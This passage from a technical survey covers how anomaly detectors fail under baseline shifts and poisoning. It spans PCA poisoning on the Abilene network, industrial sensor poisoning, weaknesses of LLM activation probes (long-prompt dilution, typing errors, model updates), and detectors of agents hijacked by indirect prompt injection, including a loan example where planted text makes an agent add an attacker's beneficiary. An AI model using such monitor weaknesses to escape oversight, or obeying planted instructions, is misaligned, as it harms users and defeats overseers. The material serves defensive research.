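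The same jump in one feature can therefore trigger the autoencoder and the Gaussian mixture but not the isolation forest. If an attacker caused the jump, the isolation forest misses the attack, which may be what happened on Edge-IIoTset. If a software update caused it, the other two detectors raise many false alarms, while the isolation forest appears stable. An engineer who picks the isolation forest because it raised no alarm during an update may be picking it for the same insensitivity that makes it miss attacks.

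These tendencies don't always hold. A Gaussian mixture can miss attacks if its training data included several regimes and it covered them with one broad cluster, since an attack may then fall inside that cluster. An autoencoder can rebuild some simple records well even if it has never seen anything like them. At Kyoto, where the later attacks resembled the early harmless traffic, the isolation forest and the autoencoder failed in the same direction.

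## Attackers who slowly move a network's traffic baseline

The detectors tested on the Kyoto traffic failed partly because their baselines were years old. Network operators can avoid this by retraining their detectors, often once a week. But if last week's traffic sets this week's baseline, anyone who can send traffic through the network can influence what the detector treats as normal. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) measured how much an attacker could gain from this on Abilene, an American research network.

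### How the detector learns the usual pattern

Abilene was a backbone network that carried traffic between 12 regional hubs. The detector was meant to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, while the flood was still crossing the network. Every five minutes it received 54 measurements of the total traffic volume on the network's links. Each total combined traffic from many routes, so the detector could not directly measure how much traffic each hub sent to each of the others.

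These volumes tend to rise and fall together, for example between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns. It treats each set of 54 measurements as a point in a space with 54 dimensions and finds the direction in which the points vary most. Then it finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, sets out how the detector uses them:

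residual = (I − VVᵀ)(x − x̄)

Here x is the new set of measurements, x̄ is the mean of the training data, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are the four directions. Multiplying x − x̄ by VVᵀ gives the part of the deviation that follows the usual pattern. The residual is the rest of the deviation, and the detector raises an alarm if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has only two links, whose volumes always rise and fall together, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The main direction is the diagonal. If both volumes rise to 140, the residual is zero. If only the first rises to 140, the deviation is (40, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (20, 20). The residual is (20, −20), with a squared length of 800. The detector reacts to the smaller total increase because that increase breaks the pattern of the links rising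 together.

PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, so an attacker can tilt them by adding variance. Suppose the attacker spends a week adding junk traffic to the first link, and this traffic varies independently with a standard deviation of 20. After retraining, the main direction is about 32 degrees from the first link's axis instead of 45. An attack that raises the first link by 40 above its mean now leaves a residual of about 440 instead of 800, because the retrained detector treats some independent variation on this link as normal.

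### How much extra traffic the attacker needed

In the Abilene experiments, the attacker controlled one hub and could add traffic but not delay or remove any. The attacker added junk traffic for a week along the route of the planned flood, then launched the flood after the detector had retrained. On clean data, the detector's miss rate was 4%. Adding an average of about 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

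Attackers did better still with what the researchers called a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker adds a little more junk traffic each week. The detector discards whatever it flags before retraining, but the junk traffic it accepts moves the baseline, so it accepts slightly more the following week. Growth of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* likewise found that the slow method needed much less junk traffic and took only moderately longer.

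In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran fuller tests, simulating a flood on every route in every five-minute interval of a week, or about 290,000 attacks. They also considered an attacker who could see and add to the traffic on every link and knew future traffic volumes. This attacker raised the miss rate to 38% by adding 10% extra traffic. The researchers think such an attacker is unrealistic and included it to find the method's limits.

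Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic whose normal behaviour did not change from week to week. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They argue that stable traffic is the easy case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. That is reasonable, but the test does not show how slow poisoning would work on a network whose traffic is also changing for other reasons.

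### A defence that ignores extreme values

ANTIDOTE, the defence that gave the 2009 paper its name, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that is harder to manipulate. The MAD is the median distance of the data from their median. For the volumes 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the MAD is 2. If an attacker changes the 104 to 204, the standard deviation jumps to 47, but the MAD is still 2. An attacker has to control about half the data to push the MAD as far as they like.

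ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which traffic has the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), and sets its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of past residuals. On clean data it did almost as well as the original detector. When the attacker added 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE's ability to rank attacks above normal traffic declined only slightly, while the original detector's declined sharply. With moderate poisoning, the original detector came close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE protected nearly every route, though traffic entering and leaving the network at Washington remained moderately exposed. Keeping more principal components did not protect the original detector.

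However, the MAD ignores any minority of unusual data, including the first days of a legitimate regime shift. In the failed-login example, a detector using the median and MAD over a 30-day window would have raised frequent false alarms for about ten days instead of three.

Nelson describes a similar drawback in a defence for SpamBayes, an email spam filter. An attacker can send emails stuffed with ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified between 18% and 96% of legitimate messages, depending on which words the attacker chose. The defence tests how each new email would affect the filter's accuracy and rejects the harmful ones. It caught all the word-stuffed emails, but Nelson warns that it may also reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow the filter's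 learning.

### Are industrial detectors harder to poison?

Defenders fared much better in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), which tested poisoning against an autoencoder that monitored data from SWaT, the small water treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings, but the controller and the detector received the same false values. The attacker tried to move the readings gradually towards those of a planned attack, so that the retrained detector would accept that attack. This failed for all ten of the recorded attacks tested.

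They left out five other attacks that also falsified sensor readings. Those sensors had behaved differently in the training and test periods, so the detector could not model them well. The encouraging result therefore applies to the sensors whose normal behaviour was stable.

Two years later, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues largely reversed the result in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). They tested seven SWaT attacks that falsified water levels. Poisoning hid all seven from a detector that examined two time steps at once, and six of them from detectors that examined 10, 20 or 30. It also hid the three attacks they tried on data from two water distribution systems.

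The change may come partly from differences in the test setup. The recordings of SWaT under attack contain the false readings but not the true ones, which an attacker would know. The 2020 study had to work around the missing readings, while the later study recreated the attacks on clean data. The later detectors also monitored only the three or four signals that each attack affected, so they may have had less chance to detect an inconsistency elsewhere in the plant.

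The attacker faced a harder test in a simulated chemical plant, because the plant's controllers reacted to the false readings and changed the other signals. Kravchik and colleagues designed four attacks that forced the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts during each attack. After poisoning, it raised no alerts during three of the attacks. It raised 71 during the fourth, but too late to prevent the shutdown.

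To do this, Kravchik and colleagues ran many simulations and trained separate models to predict how the plant would respond. Few attackers could prepare so thoroughly. Across 70 combinations of settings, poisoning that worked on an autoencoder never hid an attack from a different type of neural network, although it did make the attacks look less unusual.

Lower alarm thresholds made poisoning harder, because each false reading has to stay below the threshold to enter the training data. An operator who raises the threshold during a flood of false alarms gives up some of this protection. Examining longer sequences usually helped too, and it lowered the average F-score on SWaT only slightly, from 0.846 with one time step to 0.824 with forty. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed eight poisoned sequences to defeat one detector and five to defeat another, but 62 to defeat both together.

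### When attack records end up in the training data

An attack can also enter the baseline by accident, for example when someone exports a plant's records and misses the label on part of an attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested how much this would harm eleven detectors on the SWaT data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). They added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of it. They picked these records at random in some tests and chose those closest to the average normal record in others. They also added mild noise to normal records, which had little effect.

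| Detector | F-score, clean training data | Lowest F-score with contamination |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.75 | 0.57 |
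| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Contamination sharply lowered the F-scores of the five detectors that did best on clean data. Random contamination of just 1% cut KNN's F-score from 0.85 to 0.34 and that of the LSTM autoencoder, which reconstructs sequences of readings, from 0.88 to 0.44.

KNN is vulnerable because it accepts any record that has a few close matches in the training data. At 1% contamination, the training data contained about 2,800 attack records from only a few dozen attacks, so many attack records in the test had close matches. The test probably exaggerates this effect for most detectors. Ozbek and colleagues note that they split the records at random, so one second of an attack could be in the training data and the next in the test. A new attack would have fewer close matches.

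The isolation forest's performance did not drop, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of attack records, compared with 14% for local outlier factor. Its stability may again come partly from a lack of sensitivity.

PCA may have done better in Ozbek and colleagues' tests than in the Abilene experiments because the attackers differed. The Abilene attacker concentrated the extra variance on the route of the planned flood. Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records without tailoring them to PCA. After contamination, they also reset each detector's threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks. An operator whose normal data have just changed is unlikely to have such data.

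### Shifts that attackers make and shifts that they exploit

In the Abilene and industrial experiments, the attacker created the shift. Creating a shift takes time and access to the data, and each step has to be small enough to pass the current detector. In the failed-login example, the intruder benefited from a shift that somebody else had caused. An attacker in that position doesn't have to prepare the detector, and the staff already have an innocent explanation for the alarms.

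Baseline shifts caused by an attacker need different defences from legitimate regime shifts. If an attacker is moving the baseline, the movement is evidence of the attack. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral dissertation, uses the drift caused by poisoned data to detect an attack under way, although this makes the anomaly detector less accurate. Engineers could also compare current traffic with an old baseline. Traffic that grows by 5% a week looks almost unchanged from one week to the next, but after ten weeks it is up by 63%. Neither method would help much during a legitimate regime shift, when the baseline should move and the old one is out of date.

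Poisoning could be especially effective during a genuine abrupt change, when operators most want to update quickly. Both industrial studies assume that the detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, and Kravchik and Shabtai justify this by saying that drift is gradual. After an abrupt change, that rule would also exclude the new normal behaviour. If the operator therefore suspends it, an attacker no longer needs to move in small steps.

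None of these experiments tests that situation. The slow attack on Abilene used stable simulated traffic, Kravchik and Shabtai excluded the sensors whose behaviour had changed, and Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector only once. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) contaminates a detector's training data and also inserts sudden level shifts into test data, but apparently in separate experiments. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* comes closer, because its attackers inject false data during a genuine drift. However, it studies classifiers that learn from labelled examples. There seems to be no published test of that situation for anomaly detectors that learn only from normal data.

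It is hard to predict whether quick updating helps or hurts an attacker. Kravchik and colleagues point out that ordinary changes in a plant can undo slow poisoning before the attacker is ready to use it. But quick updating also gives the attacker a larger share of the training data. A twelve-hour attack makes up 7% of a one-week window, 25% of a two-day window and 50% of a one-day window. A 50% share is enough to defeat even the median absolute deviation (MAD).

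## Activation probes when prompts, data or models change

An activation probe monitors the numbers inside a language model, whereas the detectors described so far monitor payments, logs, pumps or network traffic. Like those detectors, it can raise many false alarms or stop raising alarms when conditions change, and simple arithmetic explains some of these failures.

### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The activations also depend on the text before the token, so "inject" can have different activations in a question about vaccines than in one about databases.

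A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average over its tokens:

score = *b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w** · **x**ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* at one chosen layer, **w** is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The model already computes the activations, so a probe adds very little computation.

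Engineers usually train a probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts and then freeze it. A probe therefore has no baseline of normal behaviour and, unlike DeepLog or an autoencoder, does not flag inputs just because they are unfamiliar. It is closer to LightGBM, the fraud detector trained on labelled payments.

How much a change in prompts affects a probe's score depends less on how unusual the new prompts are than on the direction in which their activations move. Suppose a model had only two activations per token and the probe gave them weights of 1 and 0. Even a large change in the second activation would not affect the score, but a modest change in the first could move harmless prompts above the threshold or harmful ones below it.

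### Short prompts in training, long prompts in use

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in public versions of Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because a programmer who wants to fix a vulnerability and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask similar questions.

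The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, about 3,200 in all. They then tested the probes on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most Gemini could accept. They made these by surrounding an ordinary coding question or a harmful request with whole software repositories. A company would face a similar shift if its customers switched from pasting in single questions to pasting in entire codebases.

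The researchers also chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
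| Maximum | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an LLM monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The first three probes gave similar results on short prompts. On long prompts, the two averaging probes missed nearly every attack, while the maximum probe caught every attack but flagged four-fifths of the harmless prompts. An isolation forest and an autoencoder can also fail in opposite directions.

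### Why averages go quiet and maximums go off

Suppose every harmful token scores +9, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if its average score is above 0. A 500-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages +1, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are part of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt, and the probe doesn't flag it.

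Lowering the threshold to −0.9995 would separate the two in this example, but real harmless tokens don't all have the same score. The averages of two ordinary repositories probably differ by far more than 0.001, which would hide the attack's contribution. So the averaging probe probably ranks long prompts poorly, in addition to having the wrong threshold for them.

An attention-weighted average gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token weighs 100 times as much as a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens supply 92% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

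The maximum probe avoids dilution because it uses only the most suspicious tokens. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives the token 20 scores. For each of the 20, the probe takes the highest value anywhere in the prompt, and adds these up. An attack's highest scores still count in full, however much harmless code surrounds it.

But a longer prompt gives chance more tries. Suppose that one harmless token in a million scores high enough to set off the alarm, and that tokens are independent. The chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt with *n* tokens is then

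1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one token in a million triggers a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.01% in a 100-token prompt and 59% in a 900,000-token prompt. The 82% that Kramár and colleagues measured would take only about two such tokens per million. These calculations assume that tokens are independent, but neighbouring lines of code resemble each other, so the true numbers will differ. As with California's benefit claims, volume alone produces more false alarms, so the rate per prompt can rise sharply even when the rate per token stays constant.

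An engineer could set a higher threshold for long prompts, but the probe might then miss many harmful requests. Keeping the false alarm rate at 0.01% for 900,000-token prompts would require a threshold so high that only one harmless token in nine billion crosses it.

A version of the maximum probe with fewer scores per token flagged only 7.8% of the long harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of the long attacks. Results for probes of this type also varied greatly between training runs, so the 82% figure is not typical of all of them.

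### Three repairs for long prompts

The most direct fix is to train on long prompts. This cut the attention-weighted probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to about 1%, with false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out.

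Another repair, the rolling-window probe, needs no long training prompts. It averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and takes the highest average. In the example above, if one harmless token scores +5 and its nine neighbours score −1, the plain average of that window is −0.4, below the threshold of 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens fills many windows completely, and these score +9 however long the rest of the prompt is. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found one that performed similarly.

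A false alarm rate of 1.2% is still high if attacks are rare. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be for real attacks.

The rolling-window probe missed 26% of test conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged only over several turns, perhaps because the training data included just 41 such attacks. Another linear probe, which takes the maximum of a running average, missed only 5% of them but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues found no design that was best under every kind of change.

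The last repair is a cascade that combines a probe with an LLM monitor. It accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the uncertain ones in between to the LLM monitor. When it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade could match or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

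A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only when the probe's score is uncertain. The averaging probe would therefore be a poor first stage for long prompts. In the example, it gives the long attack a score of −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt, so the cascade would never send the attack to the LLM monitor. The researchers built their cascade on the rolling-window probe, which largely avoids this problem.

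The LLM monitor can also miss more attacks when they are long. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. An operator who uses a small model as the second stage to save money could therefore miss long attacks that the first stage had correctly flagged.

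### Changes that do little harm

Running the same language model with a different batch size (how many prompts the hardware processes together) or numerical precision (how many digits it keeps) hardly affects a probe, even though both affect rounding. The activations in use are therefore never quite the same as those used to train the probe.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this matters by comparing the verdicts of 768 probes on three small models. When the probes used the last token of the prompt, only about one in 1,300 verdicts (0.076%) changed. No probe's accuracy moved by more than half a percentage point.

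Verdicts on text the models wrote were less stable. By the twentieth token of a reply, 2.8% of verdicts changed. Rounding can decide which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and a different word leads to a different reply. Where the replies had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with about 0.15% where they had stayed the same. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake when the text has also changed. The changes went about equally in both directions, and the AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

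These probes classified film reviews and detected spam text messages, which are easier tasks than telling good questions about computer security from bad ones. More verdicts might change on a harder task, where more cases lie close to the threshold. Khatri also found one setting that broke the monitor completely. In a 16-bit format, some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number the format could represent, so the probes had no usable input.

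Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, also does little harm. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that it reduced a frozen probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases.

A probe can withstand some changes in the prompts as well. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of names, each paired with a task, then irrelevant text, then a question asking for one name's task. A probe estimated the right answer from the activations, and the researchers treated a different answer from the model as a sign of error. On average across 16 models, this method detected errors better than the model's own confidence did.

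They then froze the probes for six models and changed the names and tasks, the irrelevant text, or the amount of interference. Under each change, the method kept its advantage on all six models, averaging 0.100 in AUROC compared with 0.120 under the original conditions. When they combined two changes, the method did worse than the model's own confidence on one of the six, where its advantage had already been tiny.

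This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the task is artificial and has one-word answers. The advantage is a difference between two AUROCs, so it would stay the same if both methods got worse by the same amount. In the main test, a simpler measure of the model's uncertainty that needs no probe did about as well.

### Typing errors near the end of a message

Typing errors can make a probe less accurate, depending on which tokens it uses, even when people and language models still understand the message. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B that used only the activations at the end of the user's message. They trained it to recognise malicious requests using prompts from 29 public datasets, then added an average of 3.3 ordinary errors to each test message, such as a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a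 question mark. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages without the added errors and 85.4% with them.

The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so an operator who tracked nothing else might not have noticed. The errors lowered the scores of malicious messages more than they raised those of harmless ones, and adjusting the threshold could not fully restore performance.

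A typing error rotates the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that rotation remains about ten tokens later. An error in the last word can therefore disrupt a probe that uses only the end of the message, while the same error in the first sentence may barely affect it.

This suggests two repairs. One is to use a probe that uses the whole message, since such probes lost at most half a percentage point. The other is to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and apply a retrained probe at the end of that text, where the effect of the error has faded. This probe caught 98.7% of malicious messages with typing errors and 99.3% of those without. The system discards the added text before the model replies to the original message. Training the original probe on messages with errors helped less, raising its detection rate to 93.8%.

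Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few typing errors, just as it dilutes a short attack in a long prompt, but it can't remove errors that are everywhere. When David and colleagues put an error in every second word, one probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17 percentage points, more than twice as much as the probe that used only the end of the message. Attention-weighted and maximum probes lost about 4 points.

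Few people type that badly, and the researchers present even their milder set of errors as a stress test rather than a sample of real typing. But the share of messages with errors could still jump, for instance when a company launches a phone app for a service people had mostly used at a desk.

### New data do more damage than typing errors

David and colleagues also trained their probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. Without typing errors, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the probe that used the end of the message caught only 39% of malicious prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. The added text raised this to 47%.

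The researchers reset the threshold for each dataset, so an outdated threshold can't explain the loss. The ranking itself got worse, as it did with LightGBM during the pandemic. The probes had presumably learned features that separated the classes only in the training datasets, such as one research group's style of writing attacks. Testing on a random sample of the same datasets would have hidden this weakness, as random splits of network traffic can hide the effect of time.

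### New versions of the same model

A probe depends on one model's activations, so a new version of the model can make the probe less accurate even if users behave as before. Companies often make new versions by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. Duan tested probes for four subjects on two small models before and after various updates. Fine-tuning reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and lowered it to below 0.70 in about 14%.

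Across all types of update, probes for personal information had a drop of this size in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes related to the model's refusals.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. Probes that Duan retrained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, suppose a probe uses only the first of two activations, and fine-tuning moves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts to the second. The old probe becomes useless, although a new one could separate the prompts perfectly.

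Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

A probe can keep its AUROC after a model update and still fail in use because its false alarm rate has changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven.

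| Update | False alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from the base model to the instruction-following model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first update would cause a flood of false alarms, and the second would leave operators with a monitor that raises few alarms and misses nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts. The AUROC hardly changed in either case. None of the 18 would have counted as outdated by Duan's criteria.

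The two studies' results differ on how often updates damage the ranking. Duan's probes used only the last token and were trained on fewer than 700 examples, while Shire and Kim's averaged over the prompt and were trained on 3,200. This may have made Shire and Kim's probes more robust to updates, but the models, updates and subjects also differed.

As in the failed-login example, the main fault was an outdated threshold, which is easy to fix here. In nine of their tests, the researchers ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that 1% of them exceeded. This brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target on average. For the first Mistral update, the new threshold lowered the share of harmful prompts caught to 35%, slightly below the 40% caught before the update, because much of the apparent gain had come from flagging more prompts of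 every kind.

The operator of a language model can run last year's prompts through this year's model, and already knows which of those prompts are harmless. This gives the detector the outside information it needs to tell a harmless change from an attack. Operators of older detectors rarely have this option. A bank, for example, could not ask its 2019 customers to repeat their purchases under a lockdown. The method works only while the stored prompts resemble current ones, so it would not help much if a new model also attracted new kinds of users.

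Setting the threshold from live traffic is riskier. One method adjusts the threshold after an update so that the probe flags the same share of all prompts as before. If the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the method raises the threshold to keep the flagged share constant. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probes then caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. A sliding window has much the same problem, because it includes the attack in its baseline of normal behaviour.

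Comparing the stored prompts' scores before and after an update can also show whether the update needs attention. A check that used only the average and spread of the scores flagged 92% of the damaging changes and cleared 90% of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores caught 97% of the damaging changes but cleared only 54% of the others, because many changes in the scores don't matter. A check based on a drop in AUROC caught 2% of the damaging changes.

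### Moving a probe to a different model

An ordinary probe doesn't work on an unrelated model, because the same position in the list of activations generally means something different in each model, even when the lists are the same length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per token.

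Their solution is to describe each text by how it relates to a fixed set of 300 to 600 examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors. The system joins a model's activations from all layers into one long list **u** for the new text and **v** for an anchor, and computes the angle between them:

angle = arccos( **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖) )

With 300 anchors, a text becomes a list of 300 angles. If two models place a question about explosives close to the anchors about weapons and far from those about cooking, the angles will be similar even though the raw activations are not. A probe trained on one model's angles can then work on the other's, without labelled examples from the second model.

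Moving a probe to another model often succeeded. Probes that recognised unsafe replies had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88 on two datasets when used on their own model, and 0.86 and 0.84 when moved to another. Changing the model and the dataset together lowered the AUROC to 0.65 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. The loss in practice may be larger, because the share of unsafe replies caught at a fixed false alarm rate fell more than the AUROC.

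A probe that works across several models can still fail on another. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a maths problem correctly. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 when moved among four models, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when moved to a fifth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Probes trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79, so its activations contained the information, and probes for trivia questions had transferred to it without difficulty. The researchers suspect that its different architecture may be responsible but could not test this. An operator would have had no warning from the results on the other four models, and would have needed labelled solutions from GPT-OSS to discover the failure.

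## Detectors of hijacked AI agents when the tools and tasks are new

A company that uses an AI agent through another firm's service usually can't see the model's activations, so it can't attach a probe, but it can usually see the agent trace. Agent logs record intermediate decisions and tool calls that the final answer often leaves out, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Several research groups have built detectors that search traces for signs that an attacker has taken control of the agent. These detectors can face a regime shift whenever the company gives its agents new tools or a new kind of work.

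### How a tool's output can redirect an agent

At each step, an agent chooses a tool, passes it arguments and reads the result. The result is added to the text that the model processes, alongside the user's instructions. A language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. An attacker can therefore try to hijack the agent by planting instructions in an email, web page or database record that it is likely to read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

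*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives an example in which a bank customer asks an agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent checks the customer's credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The result lists a $500 fee, followed by a fake policy that tells applicants to send sensitive information to a "security audit" address. The address resembles the bank's but doesn't belong to the bank. The agent treats the policy as real and adds the address as a beneficiary.

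A harmless trace can look much the same. In another of their examples, an agent finds an email asking the reader to forward a document to an audit address, then sends two colleagues a summary that mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the user had asked for the summary. Pinjari and Saint-Germain call such harmless traces hard negatives.

### Two collections of traces and five trained detectors

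In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used two collections to test how well detectors work when attacks are rare, when tools are new and when traces come from a new source.

The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 12,536 traces in AgentDrift. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. They use 103 tools, and no tool appears in more than one of the five fields. They consist of 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted, 1,500 hard negatives and 4,000 ordinary harmless traces.

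AgentDojo provides recordings of real agents working in simulated email, Slack, travel and bank accounts. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while a planted instruction might tell it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. A program then checks whether the attack succeeded. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 runs without an attack, from five models dating from 2024 and early 2025.

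They trained five kinds of detector:

- The behaviour detector is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' results.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tools in order, along with the same ten features.
- The embedding detector uses a pretrained language encoder to turn the text of each step into numbers. It follows the design of DriftNet, a detector by the makers of AgentDrift.
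- The word detector is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole trace, including the planted text.

Like LightGBM on the card payments, all five detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless cases. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data, and did not adjust it to the test data.

### Twelve false alarms for each true one

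In eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues checked, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test data. Real hijackings are probably much rarer, so the researchers also calculated each detector's precision at lower attack rates.

With familiar tools, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless traces. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alarms, of which only 15 would be true, a precision of 7.6%. Axelsson applied the same base-rate arithmetic to computer intrusions in 2000.

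Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. False alarms could triple if a company's accounts department started using agents to pay invoices and forward documents to auditors, even with the same attackers, tools and detector.

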